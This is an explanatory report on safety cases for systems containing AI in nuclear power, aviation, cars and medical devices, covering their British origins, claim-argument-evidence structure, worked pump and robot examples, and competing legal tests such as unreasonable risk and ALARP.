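# Safety cases for AI in nuclear power, aviation and medicine: showing the absence of unreasonable risk

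## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a written argument in which a company uses evidence to show that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, the companies that run nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms must write one, and an independent assessor, usually from the regulator, checks it for flaws. The method is decades older than modern AI. Engineers now want to apply it to systems that contain AI because, as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes, tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving are gradually passing from people to software. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medical devices must therefore all decide what a company has to show before an AI component may do work in which a mistake can kill.

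A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a blocked tube between a drug pump and a patient. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety measure, such as an alarm, lowers the risk, and what remains is the residual risk, which is almost never zero. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the usual order of work: engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risks, monitor them, set an acceptable level of risk, and record all of this. The safety case uses that record to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. How low the residual risk must be depends on the regulator, but in several industries the test is whether any unreasonable risk remains.

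### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting rules

Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator specifies the safety measures, such as fitting a particular valve or covering a deck with water spray, and an inspector can check compliance against a list. Under a goal-setting rule, the regulator specifies only the result, for example that a fire must not trap the crew, and the company decides how to achieve it. The company must then show that its measures achieve the result, and in Britain it often does so with a safety case.

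The main argument for setting goals instead of detailed rules is that a company knows its own plant better than the regulator does, and that detailed rules lag behind technology. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and also criticised detailed rules because a company can satisfy every one without understanding its risks. But they found that, when regulators set goals, companies were sometimes confused about what "reasonably practicable" risk reduction meant and needed detailed guidance. Staff at both companies and regulators also needed training to write or judge a safety case.

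Few regimes are purely one or the other. *Safety Cases* (Zotov, 2021), a paper for air accident investigators, gives an example of a rule that has to stay prescriptive. Pilots who navigate by sight along a road or coastline must all keep it on their left, so that aircraft coming the other way pass at a distance. No airline could derive this rule from its own safety case, because it works only if everybody follows it. The academic Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, points out that an obligation to write a safety case is itself a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson, a risk consultant who reviewed her paper, accepts this only "in a narrow, academic sense". That seems fair, because the obligation fixes the form of the demonstration but leaves the choice of safety measures open.

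### Windscale and Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a dedicated inspectorate. Habli and colleagues date the adoption of safety cases to 1965, when Parliament passed the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. The Act consolidated earlier law going back to 1959 and restricted reactors to licensed sites, but exempted the state's Atomic Energy Authority. Most licence conditions still set goals, according to the *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* from the present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). One of them requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

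Offshore oil regulation, by contrast, started with detailed rules. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing thirteen people, and how the inquiry that followed called for statutory rules of this kind. Parliament passed an enabling Act in 1971, and officials then took about eight years to write the full set of regulations. Those on well control came last, in 1980, four years after the Piper field had begun producing oil. Meanwhile, a government committee under Lord Robens had reported in 1972 on workplaces in general. It concluded that Britain had too much detailed safety law, and that this encouraged people to see safety as the government's job.

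On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the findings to the House of Commons in November 1990. He said that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, but that Cullen thought the system put too little emphasis on auditing how the operator, Occidental, managed safety (Hansard, 1990).

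Zotov uses the platform's fire sprays to illustrate how a sensible rule can backfire. Regulations required the operator to cover the whole production deck with water. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater, so the operator had to use fine nozzles, which kept getting blocked by salt-water corrosion. Much of the deck could not have sustained a fire, and if the operator had been allowed to protect only the parts that could burn, it could have fitted wide nozzles that stayed clear. The example is instructive but not a full explanation, because Zotov wrote three decades later and gives no specific source for the nozzles, and the opposition's Frank Dobson said in the same Commons debate that someone had left the automatic fire pumps switched to manual control on the night.

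Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulations should require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. He wanted the new regulations mostly to set goals, but expected some detailed rules to remain. The government agreed, and the regulations came into force in 1993. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over offshore safety, and according to its *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. After 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE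 had accepted. Railways also adopted safety cases after disasters, and high-rise housing did so most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Whether safety cases prevent accidents is disputed.

### The parts of a case

ONR's *Safety cases*, which its inspectors have used since June 2026, describes a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is a statement that the company sets out to show is true. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Zotov defines a safety case in plain English as the evidence "together with the argument that makes sense of the evidence."

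Every safety case also needs context and assumptions. Context defines the terms and states where the claim applies. For example, a system that is safe on an adult ward may not be safe in an ambulance. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, notes that writers can use an explicit assumption to mark uncertainty or to flag something another party has to settle.

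Many companies draw these parts as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this in the 1990s. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) that works on assurance cases, the wider term for such arguments about any property, including security. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle, and a reference to evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. The writer can place a "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, between a goal and the smaller goals beneath it. Astah's software manual *Model Elements in GSN* defines a strategy as the nature of the inference between those goals. Other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications.

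Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, is the other common notation, and Adelard did much to develop it. It has fewer symbols, one each for claims, arguments and evidence. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on either notation, or on any diagram, as long as the logic is sound.

### A worked example: the pump alarm

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks or clots, the drug stops reaching the patient. A conventional pump measures the pressure that builds up behind the blockage and sounds an alarm when the pressure passes a fixed threshold. A small safety case for that alarm might look like the following example, which uses an invented pump and invented numbers.

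| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Adult general ward; flow of 5 to 500 ml an hour; only drugs on an approved list |
| Top claim | The alarm keeps the risk from an unnoticed blockage acceptably low |
| Argument | A patient on an approved drug can go ten minutes without it unharmed. The alarm sounds within five minutes, a nurse hears it, and she arrives within four more. |
| Claim 1 | In at least 99 of 100 blockages, the alarm sounds within five minutes |
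| Evidence for claim 1 | Bench test report: 300 blockages at the slowest flow, 300 alarms, longest delay 4 min 20 s |
| Claim 2 | A nurse at the ward station hears the alarm |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Sound test report: 65 decibels at the distance of the station |
| Claim 3 | A nurse who hears the alarm reaches the pump within four minutes |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Timed drill on the ward: 60 alarms, slowest response 3 min 30 s |
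| Assumption | Staff leave the alarm volume at its factory setting |

Two steps of reasoning connect Claim 1 to its test report. The first is that pressure builds most slowly when the flow is slow, so a test at the slowest rate covers the worst case. The second is that if the alarm failed in 1 blockage out of 100, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The unbroken run is therefore fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that blockages on the bench resemble blockages on the ward, but it is no evidence that the rate is zero. The blockages that the alarm might still miss are part of the residual risk, and a fuller case would need another claim to deal with them, perhaps that nurses check every pump once an hour.

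This case has no argument linking claim 2 to its sound test report. The report may be accurate and the claim may be true, but an assessor cannot tell from a reading of 65 decibels in a test room whether anyone hears the alarm on a ward. The missing argument might be that people reliably notice an alarm that is 10 decibels louder than its surroundings, and that noise at the nurses' station never exceeds 55 decibels. Writing this down exposes the weak point, which is that nobody has measured the noise at the station. If a survey finds 62 decibels there during visiting hours, claim 2 and the top claim both lose their support, even though the figures in the sound test report are still correct.

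It is easy to make the mistake of resting a claim directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues found this in a published CAE framework for an AI system, where the claim was that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance for military projects, explains that the argument supplies the intermediate steps that make a piece of evidence relevant to a claim.

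A case like this also has to stay true after approval. If the hospital moves the nurses' station or adds a drug to the approved list, someone has to revisit the case. In nuclear power this falls to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, which owns the case and normally reviews it in full at least every ten years. Cullen thought that a safety case should first of all assure the operator itself that its systems are safe, and that satisfying the regulator came second. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single shorter guide to replace two older ones, partly to help companies turn their safety cases back into working documents that staff use.

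### Machine-learning models

The pump's threshold is a number that an engineer chose and can explain. Most current AI instead uses machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on many examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Suppose the pump's maker replaces the threshold with a model it trained on 50,000 pressure recordings, each labelled "blocked" or "clear". Training will favour whatever pattern best separates the two groups in those recordings. If nearly all the blocked examples came from a clamp on a test bench, the model may become very good at detecting clamps and still miss a slow clot, and an assessor could not find the fault by reading the code. Habli and colleagues therefore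 put the justification of the training and test data at the centre of the safety argument for a model with one specific purpose. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single intended use to test it against.

It also matters when the model stops learning. Many developers fix the parameters before release. A fixed model on the pump would treat a given pressure recording the same way in its fifth year as in the bench test, so the test report would still describe the product, even if the patients and the tubing had changed. If the model kept learning on the ward, each new batch of recordings would change its parameters. The alarm might get better or worse, but either way the 300 bench tests would have been run on an earlier version.

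## When is a risk unreasonable?

The bench tests on the infusion pump made it likely that the alarm misses fewer than 1 blockage in 100. Deciding whether that rate is low enough requires a rule on how much residual risk a company may leave in place, and legislators and standards committees have written several. In American law and in car engineering, the usual rule is the absence of unreasonable risk. British law requires a company to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The two rules sound similar but can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. An automated car that crashes less often than human drivers might leave no unreasonable risk, as European rules define it, and its maker might still breach a British-style duty by leaving out a cheap fix.

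### From American car law to ISO 26262

The phrase "unreasonable risk" entered American car law in 1966 with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The Act defined motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident does happen. Congress thus allowed some risk, and left the regulator, and in disputed cases the courts, to decide which risks were unreasonable.

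Congress used similar words for medical devices in 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, then put the phrase into a rule on evidence, 21 CFR 860.7. The rule treats a device as safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also "adequately demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

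In the same rule, "reasonable assurance" describes how sure the FDA has to be, not how much risk may remain. Suppose a pump alarm sounds in all five of its maker's blockage tests. The alarm may well be good enough, but five tests give little assurance of it. If the alarm instead misses 2,000 blockages in 10,000 tests, the FDA can be very sure about the risk, but the risk is too high.

ISO 26262 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't specify who should make that judgement or how to find out what society's moral concepts are.

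In practice, engineers seldom decide directly whether a risk is unreasonable. For each hazard, they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Steering that could lock at motorway speed would normally be rated D, the most demanding level, while a failed reading light needs only ordinary quality control. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply "to avoid unreasonable residual risk". A committee therefore made the moral judgement earlier, when it decided how much work each level should require. A company that meets every requirement for level D has done what the committee thought sufficient, but it has not measured the remaining risk.

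The context includes how long the risk lasts. A car that has lost one of its two braking circuits may be safe enough to drive to the next exit but not for a week. ISO added this idea in the 2018 edition, which defines the maximum time for emergency operation as how long the car can keep driving without an unreasonable level of risk.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions, which is its main gap for AI. A camera model that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may be running exactly as its developer built it, with no hardware fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), applies the same test of unreasonable risk to cases where the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the road. ISO has marked the 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262 for revision.

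### Automated driving rules use a human driver as the yardstick

Regulators of automated driving have given the phrase a more definite meaning. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments agreed in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance without the driver's constant attention. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to the people in the car and other road users that is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". UN negotiators have since written a broader regulation for automated driving systems, under which the manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

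The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a similar definition but uses a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations as the benchmark. Average driving includes drivers who are drunk, tired or speeding, so a system could be safer than average and still fall short of the UN standard of competent and careful driving. Elsewhere, the EU regulation narrows this gap by instructing manufacturers to take account of data on careful drivers when they set their targets.

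It also sets an indicative target for a new system of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Meeting this target would be hard to prove by driving. By the same reasoning as for the pump's 300 tests, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the target. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years, and a software change during that time could cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count as evidence.

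Both definitions refer to the *overall* level of risk, which can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Imagine a city where human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, 80 of them inside cars and 20 among pedestrians. If automated cars replaced them and deaths fell to 80, split evenly between the two groups, overall risk would fall by a fifth but pedestrian deaths would double. The system would satisfy the wording of both definitions, but ISO's reference to moral concepts leaves open questions such as whether society would accept this trade-off.

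### Edwards and the British test

The British test comes from a coal mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner killed when part of the side of an underground road fell on him. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure, but gave them a defence if this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not shore up every road in every mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

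So a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory, and the company bears the burden of proof if there is doubt. Parliament kept both rules in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this duty ALARP, because the company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The European Commission later argued that this was too lenient, because a European directive gave employers an absolute duty to ensure their workers' safety. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in 2007.

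A balancing test on its own sets no upper limit. If a measure were expensive enough, a company could in principle justify exposing its workers to a very high risk. HSE dealt with this in 1988, in a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, and extended the approach to other industries in 2001. It divides the yearly risk of death to an individual into three bands:

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What follows |
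|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or the risk comes down, whatever the cost, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | The company may run the risk in return for the benefits, if it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE would not usually press for more |

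HSE presented these figures as guidelines, not law. They cover the risk to one person, and an accident that kills many people at once causes a different kind of concern. HSE therefore suggested separately that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

The legal duty to reduce risk applies in the middle band and continues below 1 in a million, though readers of the bands often assume that it stops there or that a middle-band risk is automatically acceptable. A company with a risk of 1 in 100,000 breaks the law if it ignores a cheap improvement, and so does one with a risk of 1 in 2 million, although an inspector is unlikely to check for breaches at that level.

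Most companies argue that a risk is ALARP by showing that they follow relevant good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator recognises as adequate for a familiar hazard. They never do a calculation. Under a policy that ONR published in September 2026, its inspectors may identify good practice from official codes of practice, published guidance, and standards from abroad and from other industries. This could help a company that wants to use AI, because nuclear sites have few precedents of their own. But where no industry has settled on good practice for a component, the company has to argue from first principles, which often means estimating costs and risks.

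### What a life-saving measure may cost

In an invented example, a factory robot has a camera and a machine-learning model that stops the arm when somebody steps into its work area. The company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model misses a worker and the arm kills them. A light barrier that cuts the power without involving the model would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000. It would last 30 years and cost £400,000, including lost production during installation.

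The barrier lowers the yearly chance of a death by 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, so over 30 years it prevents 0.027 deaths on average. To express this in money, the company needs a value for preventing a death. The example uses £2 million, roughly the figure that British officials use when they assess road improvements. This figure represents what many people together would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The barrier's benefit is therefore 0.027 × £2 million = £54,000.

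The cost is about 7.4 times the benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the disproportion factor, a multiplier that no statute sets. If the factor is 10, the company must spend up to £540,000 and so has to install the barrier, but a factor of 3 lowers the limit to £162,000 and the company may refuse. Both factors appear in evidence that HSE gave to the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor and refers to in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It has declined to turn these into a formula, and expects companies to argue for a factor in the circumstances of each case.

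The calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones, which can change the answer. At 1.5% a year, the benefit falls to about £43,000 and the cost is 9.3 times as large, still within a factor of 10. At 3.5%, the benefit is about £33,000 and the ratio is 12, so the company may refuse even at the higher factor.

The risk estimate matters more. Suppose the true risk could be ten times higher or lower than the company thinks, and the barrier removes 90% of it in every case.

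| Yearly risk without the barrier | Benefit over 30 years | Cost divided by benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £5,400 | 74 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | £54,000 | 7.4 | May refuse | Must install |
| 1 in 100 | £540,000 | 0.74 | Must install | Must install |

If the risk is 1 in 100, the calculation doesn't matter, because the risk is ten times HSE's limit for workers. If it is 1 in 10,000, the barrier is a poor use of money under either factor. So a tenfold error in the risk estimate can matter more than the choice between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10.

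Errors of this size are easy to make with a machine-learning model. If the pump's alarm failed once in 1,000 blockages, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be about 74%, and if it failed once in 10,000, the chance would be about 97%. A clean run of 300 tests therefore barely helps to distinguish the two rates. The robot's model is even harder to test, because its safety depends on how it handles rare sights, such as a worker crouching under a tarpaulin.

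Using only the middle estimate would understate the case for the barrier. If the company thinks the three risks in the table are equally likely, the average benefit is about £200,000, because the high estimate raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The cost is then only twice the benefit, so the company must install the barrier even at a factor of 3. Uncertainty about the model is therefore a reason to spend money on protection that does not depend on it.

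### The British revision in 2026

The factor is now under political review. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, published its findings for the prime minister in November 2025. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed an overly conservative culture for much of the cost and delay in British nuclear projects, and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, should define which risks are tolerable. It also objected to gross disproportion and preferred a plain test of proportionality.

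The Taskforce had some legal support. Lloyd Nail, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, points to *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about hearing loss among textile workers. According to *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* (Nail, 2025), the judgment described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail adds that a change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry. In the robot example, if "proportionate" meant that cost may not exceed benefit, the most that the law could make the company spend on the barrier would fall from £540,000, at a factor of 10, to £54,000.

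Ministers accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle but chose a more cautious route on this one. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, with a consultation by the summer and any changes final before the end of the year. It also announced an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply HSE's bands, including what companies must do about risks that are already broadly acceptable. The government complained that the industry had come to interpret the terms too cautiously, but said explicitly that it was not reviewing HSE's framework itself.

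The panel was due to report by June 2026. In late July ONR (2026) was still waiting for the panel's findings while consulting on new principles for its inspectors, which it intends to publish by the end of the year. The draft renames some of ONR's numerical targets "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raises several of them. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels. On 30 September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that the official clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. The Centre found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations. Companies writing safety cases in autumn 2026 had the same HSE numbers as before and were still waiting for the official interpretation of them.

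### Limits, costs and comparisons

The tests differ mainly in what they compare the risk with. Some set a limit that does not depend on cost. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", and an aircraft maker cannot argue that a safer design was too expensive. American nuclear law sets a limit without a number, requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate, though it may when considering requirements that go further. HSE's upper band is also a limit of this kind, although ALARP, which applies below it, depends on cost.

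ALARP requires more of a company than a limit does when improvements are cheap, and less when they are expensive. The company that creates the risk also pays to reduce it, so it has a motive to underestimate the risk and overestimate the cost. The FDA's test also weighs risks, but against a device's health benefits, and the same patient usually experiences both. European device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it explains as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, with no mention of money.

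The automated-driving rules rely on comparison with what people do now. This suits a machine that takes over an existing human task, and it avoids having to put a price on a life. But it requires good data about human performance, and it can't be used for tasks that nobody does today. It can also keep a poor standard in place. If surgeons harm 1 patient in 50 in a certain operation, a robot that harms 1 in 60 improves on current practice, even if a simple software change might reduce the figure to 1 in 600. The comparison gives the robot's developer no reason to make that change, whereas ALARP would require it if it were cheap.

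| Test | Wording | Who decides | Numerical anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Absence of unreasonable risk | The manufacturer, with independent reviewers for the higher levels | None for overall risk; targets for random hardware failures, below 1 in 100 million per hour at level D |
| EU automated driving | No increase in overall risk compared with manual driving | The manufacturer, then a national approval authority | Indicative: 1 death in 10 million hours |
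| ALARP | So far as is reasonably practicable | The dutyholder, then the regulator, and in a dispute the courts | HSE's bands; no fixed disproportion factor |
| US nuclear | Adequate protection | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None in the statute |
| Aviation | Extremely improbable, for catastrophic failures | The aviation authority that certifies the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
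| US devices | Benefits outweigh risks; absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury | The FDA | None |
| EU devices | As far as possible | The manufacturer, with an independent body for most higher-risk devices | None |

The aviation figure is the most precise in the table, but it is also the furthest beyond what anyone could confirm by testing a model, so a number does not make a criterion easier to apply to AI. A criterion without a number gives an assessor more room to accept other evidence, such as a simple backup that works when the model fails, but it also makes a refusal harder for the assessor to justify.

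### Is the word "reasonable" too weak?

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, objected in 2025 that the absence of unreasonable risk means only "not dangerous enough to be recalled". American law supports his objection. No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags and were not written for cars driven by software. The main check on everything else is the regulator's power to order a recall after cars go on sale, if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A company that promises the absence of unreasonable risk therefore promises little more than to avoid a recall, and the regulator normally acts after crashes or complaints.

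The objection is weaker elsewhere. The FDA uses nearly the same phrase but expects the evidence before it approves a high-risk device. In the EU an authority has to approve an automated vehicle before sale, and the rules tie the phrase to a comparison with human driving. Koopman is therefore criticising partly the wording and partly the American habit of waiting for harm before anyone outside the company tests its claim.

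Critics of nuclear regulation make the opposite complaint, that "reasonable" has become too strict. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed abolishing the 50-year-old rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", even where they are already below the legal limits. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says the idea was fair but in practice forced companies into ever more stringent protection, and that people disagreed about what counted as reasonable. In Britain, ONR has conceded that companies and regulators have sometimes interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that led to disproportionate results.

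Because "unreasonable" is vague, it seems to favour whichever side can wait while the other makes its case. A carmaker can sell its cars until the regulator shows that the risk is unreasonable, so doubt helps the carmaker. A nuclear operator cannot start its reactor until the regulator is satisfied, so doubt leads to more studies or more concrete. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce attributed part of this caution to a system that punishes failure, and an inspector does face more blame for approving a plant that later leaks than for delaying one that would have been safe.

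There is still a good case for keeping the test flexible. A fixed figure would have to suit both a hospital pump and a reactor, and companies tend to stop improving once they reach it. Under ALARP, companies must do more as safety measures get cheaper, so a sensor that cost too much in 2016 may be compulsory today even though Parliament has not changed the law. Flexibility also leaves room for designs that the rule-makers did not foresee. ONR claims this advantage for the British framework, which it says supports "fit for purpose solutions". Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, in which a specialist in nuclear control systems comments on the Taskforce's interim report, contrasts ONR's goal-based approach with the American approach of checking compliance.

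Those advantages depend on somebody making the judgement openly. The robot's owner could state in its safety case that it assumed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, valued a prevented death at £2 million and chose a factor of 3. An assessor who thinks the factor should be 10, or who doubts that anyone could know the model's failure rate so well, then has a specific figure to challenge. If the owner writes only "the risk is ALARP", the assessor has to guess how it reached that conclusion.

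## How do nuclear regulators judge a case that includes AI?

On a British nuclear site, an inspector at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would be the one to challenge a figure such as the robot owner's disproportion factor. The operator writes the safety case and has to convince ONR. The same rules apply whether the equipment is a valve, a computer or a machine-learning model.

### How ONR assesses a safety case

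ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, one of which requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

Suppose an operator wants a model to monitor camera footage of a storage pond and warn staff of leaks. The operator's engineers would first work out what happens if the model misses a leak or raises a false alarm, what else would reveal the leak, and how good their evidence is for each safeguard. Colleagues who did not write the case would review it. An ONR inspector might then assess a sample of it. ONR tells inspectors to consider novelty and uncertainty when they choose what to examine, so a small AI component may get more of an inspector's time than a much larger but familiar steel component.

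Inspectors judge the case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which cover subjects ranging from company leadership to concrete structures. The edition in use in autumn 2026 was *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), a revision of a 2014 text. In July 2026, ONR issued a draft replacement for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Most of the principles are guidance, so an operator may take another approach if it can show that the result is equally safe.

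Several of the draft principles would apply directly to the pond camera. One is defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails the next makes up for it. Another requires the operator to identify what it is unsure about and compensate with cautious assumptions. If the operator relies on a staff member to notice that the model has gone wrong, it must define that action as a safety claim and show, by analysing the task, that the person has enough time and information to do it.

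### Two numerical targets

The principles also contain numerical targets, each with two levels. Above the limit, which ONR calls the Basic Safety Level, the risk is unacceptable. Below the objective, the Basic Safety Objective, the risk is so low that further scrutiny would be a poor use of ONR's time. Two of the targets concern deaths from radiation in an accident:

| Yearly chance of | Limit | Objective |
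|---|---|---|
| An accident killing a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents at the site killing 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

An old plant that exceeds a limit does not automatically have to close. Under the draft, its operator must show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and must have a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down.

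Each component accounts for only part of these risks, and how reliable it must be depends on the plant's other protections. Suppose a cooling fault occurs about once in 100 years and would kill someone if nothing stopped it. To reduce that person's risk to 1 in a million a year, the protection may fail at most once in 10,000 faults. If the only protection were a model that recognised the fault and shut down the plant, the operator would need about 30,000 simulated faults without a single failure to be 95% confident of meeting that figure. If the plant also had a conventional trip switch that failed once in 1,000 faults, the model could fail as often as once in 10, because 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

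The multiplication is valid only if the switch and the model fail independently. If both read the same thermometer, a broken thermometer disables both, and the second layer adds much less protection than calculated.

### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR expects the justification for a computer-based safety system to have two "legs". The first, production excellence, shows that the developer worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The second, independent confidence-building measures, requires people who did not build the system to assess thoroughly whether it is fit for purpose. ONR commissioned research on how far this approach works for AI, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that AI weakens both legs.

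The approach relies on properties of conventional programs. Suppose a program must stop a pump when the temperature reaches 90 degrees. The specification gives the number, and an engineer can point to the line of code that contains it for a reviewer to check. A tester can try 89, 90 and 91 degrees and reasonably assume that the program will treat 95 like 91. If someone finds a mistake, a programmer can correct it without changing the rest of the program.

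A model that detects cracks in photographs has no such trail. Its developer cannot describe every possible crack, and if they could, a conventional program would probably be enough. The written requirement therefore stays general ("find cracks"), and the training examples specify in practice what counts as a crack.

This undermines production excellence in two ways. First, AI developers have not settled on good practice, and Adelard warns that any attempt to define it may quickly go out of date. Second, even with a perfect standard, nobody could trace an intention through to a particular part of a model with millions of trained parameters. Engineers develop safety software in stages so that each stage exposes mistakes from the one before, and this works only if they can trace intentions in that way. Retraining the model to remove one error may also create new errors on photographs it used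 to handle correctly.

Independent checkers have a similar difficulty. They can analyse the ordinary code that runs the model and prove, for example, that the code will not crash. But they cannot tell from the model's parameters what it will do with a new photograph, so to check the model itself they rely almost entirely on tests, which cannot cover enough of the possible inputs.

A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests considering whether to replace the two legs with more detailed claims, each with its own argument and evidence. One claim might be that the training photographs include every type of crack that matters at this plant. An inspector could then see more precisely where the evidence is weak, though the operator would still have to find better evidence.

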